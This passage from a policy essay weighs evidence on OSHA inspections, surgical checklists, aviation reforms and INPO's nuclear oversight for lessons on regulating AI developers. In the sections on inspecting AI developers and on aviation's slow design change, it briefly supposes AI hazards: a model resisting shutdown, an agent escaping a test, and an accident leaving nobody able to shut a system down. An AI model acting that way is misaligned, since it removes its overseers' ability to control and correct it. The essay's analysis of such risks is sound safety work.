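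Companies can also fake a practice, for instance by setting up a reporting channel that nobody trusts. The studies of survey scores don't show that either protected reporting or a better culture reduces accidents. The case for requiring protected reporting, apart from fairness to employees, is that it gives managers and regulators information they might otherwise never get. Surveys can help by identifying teams where people know about a problem but have decided not to report it. This works only if employees answer honestly, so developers should use the results to decide where to investigate, and regulators should not set a passing score for companies.

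## Random inspections and surgical checklists

Researchers can test a specific practice more easily than a culture, because they can find out exactly who adopted it and when. The evidence for random workplace inspections is much stronger than the evidence for the hospital programmes or the staff surveys. The evidence for the surgical checklist is more mixed, because a striking first result mostly disappeared when a whole province adopted the checklist.

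### Choosing workplaces at random

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has inspected workplaces since the 1970s, and people have argued for about as long over whether inspections prevent injuries. Comparing inspected workplaces with others doesn't settle the question, because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident or a complaint. Those workplaces tend to be more dangerous to begin with, and their injuries would often fall after a bad year even without an inspection.

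From 1996 to 2006, California's inspectorate randomly selected some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 controls that had no random inspection. Each control was in the same industry and region as its match. When several workplaces qualified, the researchers chose the one with the closest number of employees.

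The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that companies must keep. Levine (2012) explained why in testimony to Congress under the same title as the study. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order the company to improve them, so an inspection can make recorded injuries rise while real ones fall. In the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

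Inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the controls. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

The researchers also checked whether inspections destroyed jobs. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimated effect on employment was +2.7% (95% confidence interval −0.5% to +5.8%), so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales was much less precise and was compatible with a fall of up to 8.4%.

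Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, which is a little generous. The researchers knew which companies the inspectorate had picked but not the full list it had picked from, so they had to build the control group by matching. Some controls may have been on the inspectorate's random list without getting a visit. The US Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, reviewed the study and rated the causal evidence as "moderate", but found that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

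The same researchers later studied a real lottery in a federal programme. OSHA had too many high-injury workplaces to inspect them all, so it selected among many of them at random. The study's plan, *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014), put the cost at about $153,000, because OSHA and others already collected the data.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports results for 13,251 workplaces. Over four years, workplaces that OSHA randomly selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those it did not select. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, which implies that inspections reduced these injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

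The journal version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. Part of the gap probably arises because inspectors also visited 24% of the control group within three years. Dividing the 3% by the difference between the two groups' inspection rates, 80% and 24%, roughly corrects for this and gives about 5%. The longer period and other choices in the analysis presumably explain the rest. The 3% figure is safer to quote because it follows the researchers' preregistered plan.

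Reducing injuries by even a few per cent can be worth much more than an inspection costs. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and *Three Essays on Nonwage Compensation* (Johnson, 2017) uses an earlier estimate that each serious injury costs $44,000. Preventing 0.8 injuries would then be worth about $35,000, though employers also have to pay for the improvements.

Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put a workplace on OSHA's main inspection list. They estimated that an inspection reduced injuries by about 20%, but only for workplaces near that cutoff. A similar analysis of a single year's data found almost no effect. They also report that most earlier studies had found little or no effect.

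### Publicity about violations

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year, so the effect of inspections depends largely on whether the other 99% respond to them. In 2009, most of OSHA's regions began issuing a press release whenever a company's penalties passed a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000. A company with a penalty just over the threshold is much like one just under it, apart from the press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this similarity to estimate how publicity affects other companies.

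*Regulation by shaming* (2020), an American Economic Association article about Johnson's study, reports that after a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. Serious accidents also became less common. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did, because a single press release can influence many workplaces. Johnson's 2022 slides, also called *Regulation by Shaming*, report effects as far as 50 km away.

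However, workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. Johnson attributes this to employers cleaning up to avoid costly demands from workers who have read the news. Most staff at AI developers have no union, but some are very hard to replace and could threaten to leave, which may give them similar leverage. But newspapers already cover AI companies closely, so an official announcement might add less than it did for a little-known factory.

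OSHA also publicized violations that its own inspectors found. If a regulator publicized incidents that AI developers reported voluntarily, developers would have a reason to report fewer.

### A checklist at eight hospitals, then at 101

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in places as different as Seattle and rural Tanzania. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, check that any necessary antibiotics were given in the past hour, and count the needles and sponges.

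The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% of 3,733 before the checklist to 0.8% of 3,955 afterwards, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The WHO estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year worldwide, and Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks.

Those percentages represent roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it. At the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% (about 17 deaths) to 0.6% (about 12), but the drop was not statistically significant. The study had no control group. Besides introducing the checklist, the researchers told each local leader where the hospital was falling short, and staff got lectures or direct guidance. Haynes and colleagues expected the benefit to come from the checklist together with "associated culture changes", so even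 a real improvement wouldn't show how much the checklist itself contributed.

A much larger test took place in Ontario, which required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist from July 2010. All the hospitals in the study had a checklist by that September. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) compared three months of surgery before the checklist with three months after it at 101 hospitals. The death rate, adjusted for differences between patients, went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

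Low statistical power can't explain why Ontario's result was so much smaller. The study covered more than 200,000 operations, and the odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. That is hard to reconcile with the fall of nearly half at the eight hospitals, or even the fall of a third at the four rich ones. The change was not statistically significant, but this doesn't rule out a benefit, because the interval includes falls of 10% or 15%. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and due to the checklist, the checklist would save about 250 lives a year in Ontario.

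Weak implementation may be part of the explanation. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but they were assessing their own compliance. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, an article in The Hospitalist, reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial published alongside the study. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell sharply among those patients but not among the others. However, staff may also skip the checklist when a patient is close to death, which would make it look more effective than it is. Ontario also didn't require team training, and studies that combined a checklist with extensive training found larger effects.

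The first result probably also overstated the checklist's benefit. People may work more carefully when they know that researchers are watching, and hospitals whose results improve are more likely to publish them. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes. If only the six hospitals that improved had published their results, the checklist would have looked like a success.

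Ontario's patients were also less likely to be in much danger, because about 61% of operations there were day surgery, compared with about 10% at the eight hospitals. The eight hospitals had plenty of room to improve. The researchers tracked six basic safety steps, and staff completed all six for only 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards.

Ontario had no concurrent control group, so something else could have hidden a benefit. Urbach and colleagues think this unlikely, because surgery tends to get safer over time, which would normally make a new practice look better. They also pointed out in 2014 that no randomized trial had shown the checklist to be effective, although hospitals could have run one. Both studies are consistent with a modest benefit in well-run hospitals and a larger one where staff often miss basic steps. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* (Bass, Shekelle and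 colleagues, 2024) includes preoperative checklists among the practices that an earlier edition strongly encouraged and that hospitals have since widely adopted.

### Practices and theories

These studies didn't depend on a theory of accidents, and they can't show which theory is right. A follower of Perrow could say that inspections prevent component failures but not system accidents. A supporter of high-reliability theory could argue that where the checklist works, it's because nurses who have just introduced themselves find it easier to speak up. Both could accept that inspections reduce injuries by a few per cent. Airlines also didn't have to choose between the theories before fitting ground-proximity warnings, which alert pilots when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

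It follows that AI policymakers don't have to wait for safety scientists to settle their arguments, and that regulators can't justify a particular practice just by citing a theory.

A regulator also needs to know how well a practice works once it is compulsory. The eight hospitals had a local leader in charge of the checklist, support from management, and researchers collecting data. Most hospitals in Ontario offered some training, but many were responding to a reporting rule, which is easy to satisfy by ticking boxes. The inspections in California were compulsory from the start, so that study measured roughly the effect a regulator could expect. If an AI developer designs its own safety review and finds that it works well, that evidence is closer to the result from the eight hospitals. Other companies might benefit much less from the same review if the law required it.

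### What an inspector could check at an AI developer

OSHA inspectors look for known hazards, such as a machine without a guard or too much of a dangerous chemical in the air, and compare what they find with written standards. The injuries these hazards cause are common enough to count.

Some hazards at AI developers are similar to those that workplace inspectors check. An inspector could check whether former employees can still log in, whether engineers have installed security updates, and who can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). These are ordinary computer security problems with written standards, and small failures happen often. Incident logging is similar too, because an inspector can pick a known incident and see whether the company recorded it. The evidence from workplace inspections is a fair reason to expect that random checks would lead companies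 to fix some problems like these, although the 3% and 9% figures don't show how many.

Levine's warning about injury logs also applies here. A good inspection would probably make a developer record more incidents, so a regulator that judged inspections by the developer's own log might conclude that they had made things worse. The regulator would need a measure that doesn't depend on what the developer records, such as how often hired hackers break in. There are also far too few frontier developers to repeat a study with 409 pairs of companies, which will limit what anyone can learn from AI audit laws.

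Inspectors cannot check for other AI hazards the way they check for a missing machine guard, because nobody has a reliable standard for hidden abilities, resistance to being shut down, or how thousands of agents behave together. An inspector can confirm that the company ran its tests and kept the results, but not that it ran the right tests.

Ordinary security lapses can still contribute to a catastrophe. A forgotten password or a server that nobody updated may let a thief steal a dangerous model or an agent escape from a test. Inspections of ordinary security could therefore remove some routes to a catastrophe, though the workplace studies can't show how much safer that would make people.

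## Why flying became safer

AI governance proposals often cite commercial aviation as a dangerous technology that good institutions made safe. Kierans and colleagues credit certification, especially the rules requiring manufacturers to document aircraft software throughout its life so that outsiders can check it. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to have anonymous incident reporting like aviation's. Independent crash investigation and crew training are the other common explanations for why flying became safer.

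Flying became far safer, but these institutions arrived over the same decades as better engines, radar and flight simulators. Nobody withheld any of them from a comparison group of airlines, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Half a century of falling risk

Arnold Barnett, a management scientist at MIT, measures the danger of flying in deaths per passenger boarding because it gives a passenger's chance of dying on a flight. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives the latest figures from Barnett and his co-author Jan Reig Torra, which cover commercial flights worldwide and include deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

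| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. Passengers in the last period were about 39 times safer than those in the first.

A single year provides very little evidence about this trend. Barnett (2020), in *Aviation Safety*, warns that yearly totals are volatile and points out that in 2017 more than four billion people flew on scheduled flights and eight died in accidents. The Seattle Times (2026) reports that the airline association IATA's measure of fatality risk nearly tripled from 2024 to 2025, although the number of fatal accidents rose only from seven to eight. Even a five-year average can depend on one event. In the two safer of Barnett's three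 groups of countries, 153 passengers died from 2018 to 2022, and 123 of them were on one China Eastern flight. Without that crash, the risk in those countries would have been about one death in 400 million boardings instead of one in 80 million.

The long-run trend is much more reliable, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. If one reform had caused most of it, one might expect the risk to drop sharply as airlines adopted that reform. Instead, the risk fell fairly steadily while jets replaced piston engines, simulators became more realistic, and airlines added systems that warn pilots when the ground or another aircraft is close. Barnett suggests that technology, training and government agencies all helped, but he and Reig Torra set out only to measure the trend.

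Some reforms had the same origin. On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and the controller had misunderstood each other's responsibilities. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*, before investigators had published their report, the FAA ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warnings, called for an incident reporting system, and set clearer rules for pilots and controllers during approaches. Comparing crashes before and after 1975 can't separate the effects of these three measures.

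Later programmes have the same problem. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Results and Analysis* (2001) describes an alliance of major US aviation organizations that aimed to cut the accident rate by 80% in the ten years to 2007. If risk had followed Barnett's worldwide trend, it would have fallen by about 50% over ten years anyway. Even if the team hit its target exactly, only about 30 of the 80 percentage points would go beyond that trend, and new aircraft might explain some of those.

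### Ground-proximity warnings

Ground-proximity warnings are easier to evaluate than most aviation reforms because they target a specific type of accident and had an installation deadline. They are meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a qualified crew flies a properly working aircraft into the ground, apparently without realizing it. The FAA gave airlines until December 1975 to install them in large aircraft, with extensions to June 1976.

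The first ground-warning devices used a radio altimeter to measure the distance to the ground below, so they gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. In 1975 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates crashes, expected them to prevent many accidents but worried about their limits just before landing. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, later reported that flying into the ground was still the largest single cause of accidents, despite hopes that the warnings would reduce it. In 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, because its warning came too late, killing 159 people. An enhanced system, available from the late 1990s, compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain and can warn the crew much earlier.

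Before requiring the enhanced system, the FAA commissioned studies of past crashes. Its rule, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), reports that the system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the crashes studied from 1985 to 1995. In one related study, the Volpe Center, a government research centre, examined the flight paths of 13 selected crashes. In another, *Estimating the Expected Effectiveness of Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning Systems* (2000), 26 experienced pilots read short accounts of 15 crashes and judged how likely the system was to have prevented them. These informed opinions about what would have happened are a reasonable basis for a decision, but they don't measure what happened once airlines had the system.

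Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, reported that no US-registered aeroplane with the enhanced system had flown into terrain. But the final deadline for installing it had passed only 14 months earlier. If US airlines made about 12 million flights in that time (an assumed round figure), the rule of three gives an upper limit of one crash in 4 million flights, a much higher rate than anyone thought likely.

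Comparing regions looks more promising, because many airlines outside North America and western Europe were slow to install the enhanced system. Don Bateman, who developed the original device and was chief engineer at its manufacturer, Honeywell, presented such a comparison in 2003. According to Flight International's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall*, he found that large jets registered in those two regions had one such crash in 93 million flights, a hundredfold improvement since 1975. Elsewhere, the rate was "stagnant" at one in 16 million.

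These figures can't all describe the same period. A hundredfold improvement implies that Western jets had a rate of about one in 930,000 in 1975. If other regions had stayed at one in 16 million since then, the Western rate would have started out 17 times higher than theirs. The regions also differed in much more than their warning devices. In 2018–22 Barnett's least safe group of countries had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the safest, far more than the sixfold gap Bateman found for terrain crashes. Bateman attributed only part of the improvement to the warnings.

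Comparing terrain crashes with other kinds of accident is a better test of ground-proximity warnings. The warnings should mainly reduce crashes into terrain, while improvements such as more reliable engines should reduce many kinds of crash. Potter notes that terrain crashes were the leading cause of death in commercial aviation when the Commercial Aviation Safety Team first met, but loss of control had overtaken them by 2006. This is what one would expect if the warnings worked. The longer record is less clear. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman*, scheduled airlines' terrain crashes per departure fell tenfold between the 1960s and 2015. Over roughly the same period, Barnett's figure for overall deaths per boarding fell more than twentyfold, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Other efforts also aimed to reduce terrain crashes, including an international task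 force that the Flight Safety Foundation set up in 1992 to halve them.

Individual incidents provide some of the strongest evidence. In December 2002 a Philippine Airlines jet approaching Guam missed a hill by a few metres after its crew got a warning. According to Bateman, the controller had received a separate alert but cancelled it without telling the pilots. Flight International reports that he counted more than 30 cases in which the enhanced system warned crews in time. Some crews might have noticed the ground anyway, and a manufacturer has an interest in a high count. Still, we can see how the device changed the outcome, which is rarely possible with a safety culture or a training course.

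The warnings very probably prevented many crashes, but they can't explain most of the improvement in aviation safety. Flying became 39 times safer, which means the risk halved more than five times. Even if terrain crashes had once caused half of all deaths, eliminating all of them would have halved the risk only once.

### Training crews to speak up

Crew resource management training teaches pilots to use the knowledge of everyone in the cockpit. Junior pilots learn to challenge a captain who is making a mistake, and captains learn to invite and accept this. Airlines introduced the training widely from around the 1980s. It met some scepticism at first but is now a normal part of pilot training.

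Evaluations have mostly found that pilots like these courses, view teamwork more favourably afterwards, and often work together better in simulators. There is much less evidence about the courses' effect on accidents, which may be because fatal accidents are rare. If the training halved an airline's fatal accident rate, researchers would need enough flights to expect nearly 50 fatal accidents among untrained crews and about 25 among trained ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The world's airlines have recently averaged about six fatal accidents a year, so the study would take roughly a decade even if half the airlines agreed to stop training their crews, which would be indefensible.

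Accident causes provide a weaker test. If crew training had improved faster than equipment, crews should have caused a smaller share of accidents over time. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported that investigators blamed crews for 70% to 77% of accidents, and that this share had stayed fairly constant for 30 years. This suggests that until 1992, whatever was making flying safer reduced crew errors and other causes at about the same rate. It doesn't show that the training failed, because most of those 30 years came before the training was widespread. Naming a single primary cause also hides what maintenance staff and controllers contributed.

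The simulator results are a reason to keep the training, because a captain who ignores a correct warning can cause a crash. An AI developer could test similar training by planting a fault in a mock release review and checking whether junior staff raise it and whether managers respond. This test would show whether people speak up about a fault they can recognize, but not how many disasters the training prevents.

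### Reports without a count of flights

After the TWA crash, the FAA invited pilots, controllers and others to report hazards before anyone got hurt. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now collects these reports. It is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, so pilots can admit mistakes that employers or regulators might otherwise never hear about. People often call such systems "no-fault", but they don't excuse everything a pilot might do.

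Reports can reveal a confusing chart or a badly worded instruction, and sometimes one report is enough to get it fixed. But they can't show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. As with workplace injury logs, the number of reports can rise while the danger falls, because people report more of what happens. More traffic would raise the number too, so analysts also need to know how many flights took place.

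Unreported events may also differ in kind from reported ones. A pilot has the most reason to report a mistake when someone else has probably noticed it, and cannot report a danger that the whole crew missed. A reporting system at an AI company would therefore miss dangers that no employee had noticed, as a staff survey would.

Someone also has to act on the reports. The NTSB found that the FAA had known for several years about the confusing terminology that contributed to the TWA crash. More reports might have added urgency, but the agency mainly failed to act on what it already knew. Proposals for AI incident reporting therefore need to specify who must respond, as well as who may report. Nobody knows how many lives aviation's reporting systems have saved, though they have very likely saved some.

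### Downer's rival explanation

The sociologist John Downer, by contrast, thinks airliners are reliable mainly because their designs change slowly, so engineers can correct them using what they learn from long service and past crashes. His explanation builds on an argument that some accidents are unavoidable for a reason Perrow overlooked.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its cabin at 24,000 feet above Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Its designers had divided the fuselage's metal skin into small panels, with strips between them meant to stop a crack from spreading. They allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches and believed that no crack could grow from undetectable to that length between inspections. On Flight 243, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly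 joined up.

Boeing's design had met the FAA's certification requirements, and the company had tested it. Engineers pressurized and depressurized a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles in the aircraft's planned life, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, properly glued and dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flaws in its glue and flew in salty air, which corroded the metal and helped the cracks grow.

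Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because engineers reasonably believed something false about a technology. It wasn't a normal accident, because it didn't come from a strange combination of small failures. Epistemic accidents are most likely in very new technology, where engineers have the least experience. Other machines of the same design have the same flaw, so these accidents are likely to recur, but engineers can also learn from them. After Aloha, engineers changed how they inspected ageing aircraft. But when a de Havilland Comet broke up over the sea in 1954, investigators couldn't find the cause, and a second Comet crashed for the same reason within months.

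The Comet crashes are better evidence for independent investigation than any comparison of accident rates, because they show what can happen when investigators don't know why an aircraft crashed. They also suggest that investigation makes later aircraft safer only if those aircraft resemble the one that crashed. Downer argues that this is one reason manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, which would have meant giving up decades of hard-won knowledge about aluminium.

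Downer's later book *Rational Accidents* extends this into a general explanation of how airliners became so reliable. Tests alone could not have shown that reliability. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate below one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would need more than 3,400 years. Certifiers therefore have to rely on the record of similar aircraft, so in Downer's view certification works largely because new airliners are so much like old ones.

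Downer's explanation fits the Comet and Aloha cases well, but those cases don't test it against the alternatives. The NTSB blamed Aloha's poor maintenance, and the airline replied that it had followed the FAA's rules and that its maintenance was no worse than other airlines'. If the NTSB was right, ordinary care might have prevented the accident. It also takes judgment to decide whether engineers' beliefs were reasonable before a crash, so epistemic accidents are almost as hard to identify as normal accidents.

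Aviation also changed more than this account suggests. Flight International notes that aircraft with digital cockpits have a better safety record than older ones, and Perrow thought exotic new materials had made aircraft safer. Downer can answer that manufacturers introduced these changes gradually and corrected them along the way, as they did with ground-proximity warnings. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any successful change can count as a slow one. A small change to an old design can also be deadly, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

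A more serious difficulty is that countries with very different safety records fly many of the same aircraft models. Older or smaller aircraft may account for some of the 36.5-fold difference between Barnett's safest and least safe groups of countries, but design experience can hardly explain all of it. Training, maintenance, air traffic control and regulation must matter a great deal too. Perhaps mature designs make very low risk possible, and good institutions determine which countries achieve it. If so, AI developers would need both mature designs and good institutions.

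### Without decades of service

An AI company that replaces its main model every few months can't build the kind of record Downer describes. The flaw in the Aloha aircraft took 19 years to appear. Kierans and colleagues argue that strict documentation has helped aviation innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability. That may be so, but if Downer is right, the same documents would give much less assurance about a new AI model, because certifiers would have no long record of similar models to compare it with.

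AI developers gain some kinds of experience much faster than aircraft manufacturers. A popular model may handle more requests in a day than an airline makes flights in a century, so common faults show up quickly. But heavy use isn't necessarily varied. Boeing's 150,000 test cycles didn't reveal the danger because none involved old, badly glued metal in salty air. Similarly, a billion ordinary conversations may reveal little about how a model would behave if it controlled a company's computers.

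Aircraft of the same design also wear out at different times. When one fails, engineers can inspect the others before they reach the same condition. Copies of an AI model are identical and don't age, so the same situation could set off the same fault in thousands of them on one day. Even after a terrible plane crash, investigators, regulators and manufacturers can fix the next aircraft. People could not learn from an AI accident in that way if it killed millions or left nobody able to shut the system down.

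If Downer is right, developers should try to recreate both aviation's institutions and the conditions for learning. They could change one major part of a system at a time and use each new model for a long period in settings where its mistakes can be reversed. They could also keep the same containment system (the barriers that limit what a model can reach) through several generations of models, so that what they learn from each failed barrier still applies to the next generation. But this would help less than it does in aviation, since a barrier that contained one model for years may not contain a more capable one. Slower change would also put a company at a greater disadvantage if its competitors didn't slow down too.

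## Why US nuclear plants improved after Three Mile Island

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran US nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. People who want AI developers to police one another often point to INPO. US plants did become much more reliable in the following decades. But INPO started work at about the same time as new government rules took effect, and some plants later got owners who earned more by keeping them running, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

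### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026. INPO is a non-profit company with a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it, and the chief executives of its 22 members sit on its board.

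INPO inspectors visit each plant about every two years. The largest reviews involve 18 to 25 experts, including people who do similar jobs at other plants. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with INPO's standards, which often go beyond what the law requires. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5, and the company's chief executive hears the results in person.

Plants must also tell INPO when something goes wrong, in some cases within six working days. If other plants might have the same problem, INPO can send all of them recommendations they must follow, and inspectors later check that they did.

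The reports are confidential. Members agree not to share them with outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, because INPO thinks staff would be less frank if their words might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, does see them, and a plant's results affect what its owner pays for insurance.

If a company ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. INPO can suspend the company's membership, but only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner hasn't reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

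### Pressure among chief executives

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* makes the best-known case that INPO changed how companies behaved. The title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. Rees describes how INPO's president showed the plants' scores to chief executives at their annual meeting, so those whose plants had done badly had to face their peers.

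Rees also describes Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose management INPO had criticized for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the board of the company that owned the plant a harsh assessment of its leaders, and the company's top two executives soon left.

This is good evidence that INPO could influence a company, and that it had much more influence once the NRC had acted. But the book doesn't show how many accidents INPO prevented, because every company joined, leaving no similar US plants outside INPO for comparison.

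### More electricity and fewer shutdowns

US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980. INPO now reports a median above 93% on a similar measure, which excludes losses beyond the plant managers' control.

Output is a poor measure of accident risk, though. A plant can produce more electricity by refuelling faster, which does nothing to prevent a meltdown and may leave less time to look for damage. Unplanned shutdowns, called scrams, are a better measure. In an automatic scram, the plant's protection system stops the reactor because something has gone wrong. The table shows averages per reactor for scrams and two other measures that the NRC tracks.

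| Measure | Fiscal 1999 | Fiscal 2003 | Fiscal 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Times safety systems came on | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Events the NRC judged significant | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The high figures for 2003 are partly due to the blackout that August, which shut down nine US reactors. Over the whole period, scrams fell by 55%. Fewer scrams make an accident less likely, because a safety system might fail during any of them. If nothing else changed, the risk from events that begin with a scram would also have fallen by 55%.

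However, the risk also depends on how often safety systems fail, and such failures were more common than scrams, at 1.68 per reactor in fiscal 1999. These failures don't necessarily become rarer when scrams do. In 1989 the NRC reported that automatic scrams were still falling, but that its six other indicators had levelled off or risen slightly. A crew can also avoid an automatic scram by shutting the reactor down by hand, or by keeping it running despite a problem that should have led them to shut it down.

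The NRC estimates accident risk more directly by studying real events and calculating how likely each was to lead to reactor core damage. It calls an event a significant precursor if that probability was at least 1 in 1,000, and for some years its target was no more than one a year.

NEI, the industry's trade association, argues in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* that reliable plants are also safer. Its evidence includes estimates of how better equipment and fewer mishaps affected the frequency of core damage. The argument is reasonable, but such estimates come from models that use equipment failures and mishaps as inputs, so they can't independently confirm that fewer mishaps mean fewer meltdowns.

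No US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. About 100 reactors have run for 45 years since then, or roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, this record is compatible with a rate as high as one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or one somewhere in the country every 15 years. The true rate is probably much lower, but we can't tell from the record alone how much safer the plants became.

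### Other reasons for the improvement

After Three Mile Island, the NRC also introduced new requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans, and put more inspectors at plants. The NRC's effect is hard to separate from INPO's because the two worked together. For example, INPO's training academy supports a board that accredits plants' training programmes, and the NRC accepts that the board's standards meet its own training rule.

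Plants also improved because engineers learned from experience how steam generators crack and how pipes wear, and the industry turned these lessons into guidance for all plants. INPO helped spread such lessons, but many would probably have spread without it.

From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and independent companies bought almost half of the country's 103 reactors. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, report that the three largest companies came to control a third of US nuclear capacity. A company with a dozen reactors can afford specialist teams and can apply lessons from one plant to the others, much as INPO does. But the sales came too late to explain any improvement in the 1980s.

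### Plants sold to private operators

Every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there is no concurrent control group for measuring the effect of membership. The sales do allow such a comparison, because some reactors stayed with price-regulated utilities. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared sold reactors, before and after their sale, with the reactors that stayed.

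Hausman found that safety had, if anything, improved after the sales, although critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners to save money. Sold plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions than she would otherwise have expected, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Hausman also cites Davis and Wolfram's estimate that the sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points, and a later replication, *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019), confirmed that output rose.

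Hausman argues that plants improved because their new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. A running reactor costs little to operate, so in a competitive market each day offline lost the owner a large profit. A regulated utility could often pass its costs on to customers, so it had less reason to worry about shutdowns.

Later research has cast doubt on the safety result. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of research on reactor shutdowns and found a much smaller effect. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The sales don't seem to have made the measured safety record worse, but the evidence that they improved it is weak.

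Even the original result has limits that matter for AI. Hausman points out that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that an owner with limited liability has too little reason to prevent one. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without such a regulator, an owner might make more money by running a damaged reactor than by shutting it down for repairs. She adds that owners may skip repairs at a plant that is about to close permanently.

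The study also says nothing about whether INPO works, since both groups of plants belonged to it.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held in the coolant. If the lining had burst, the plant's emergency systems would have had to prevent a meltdown.

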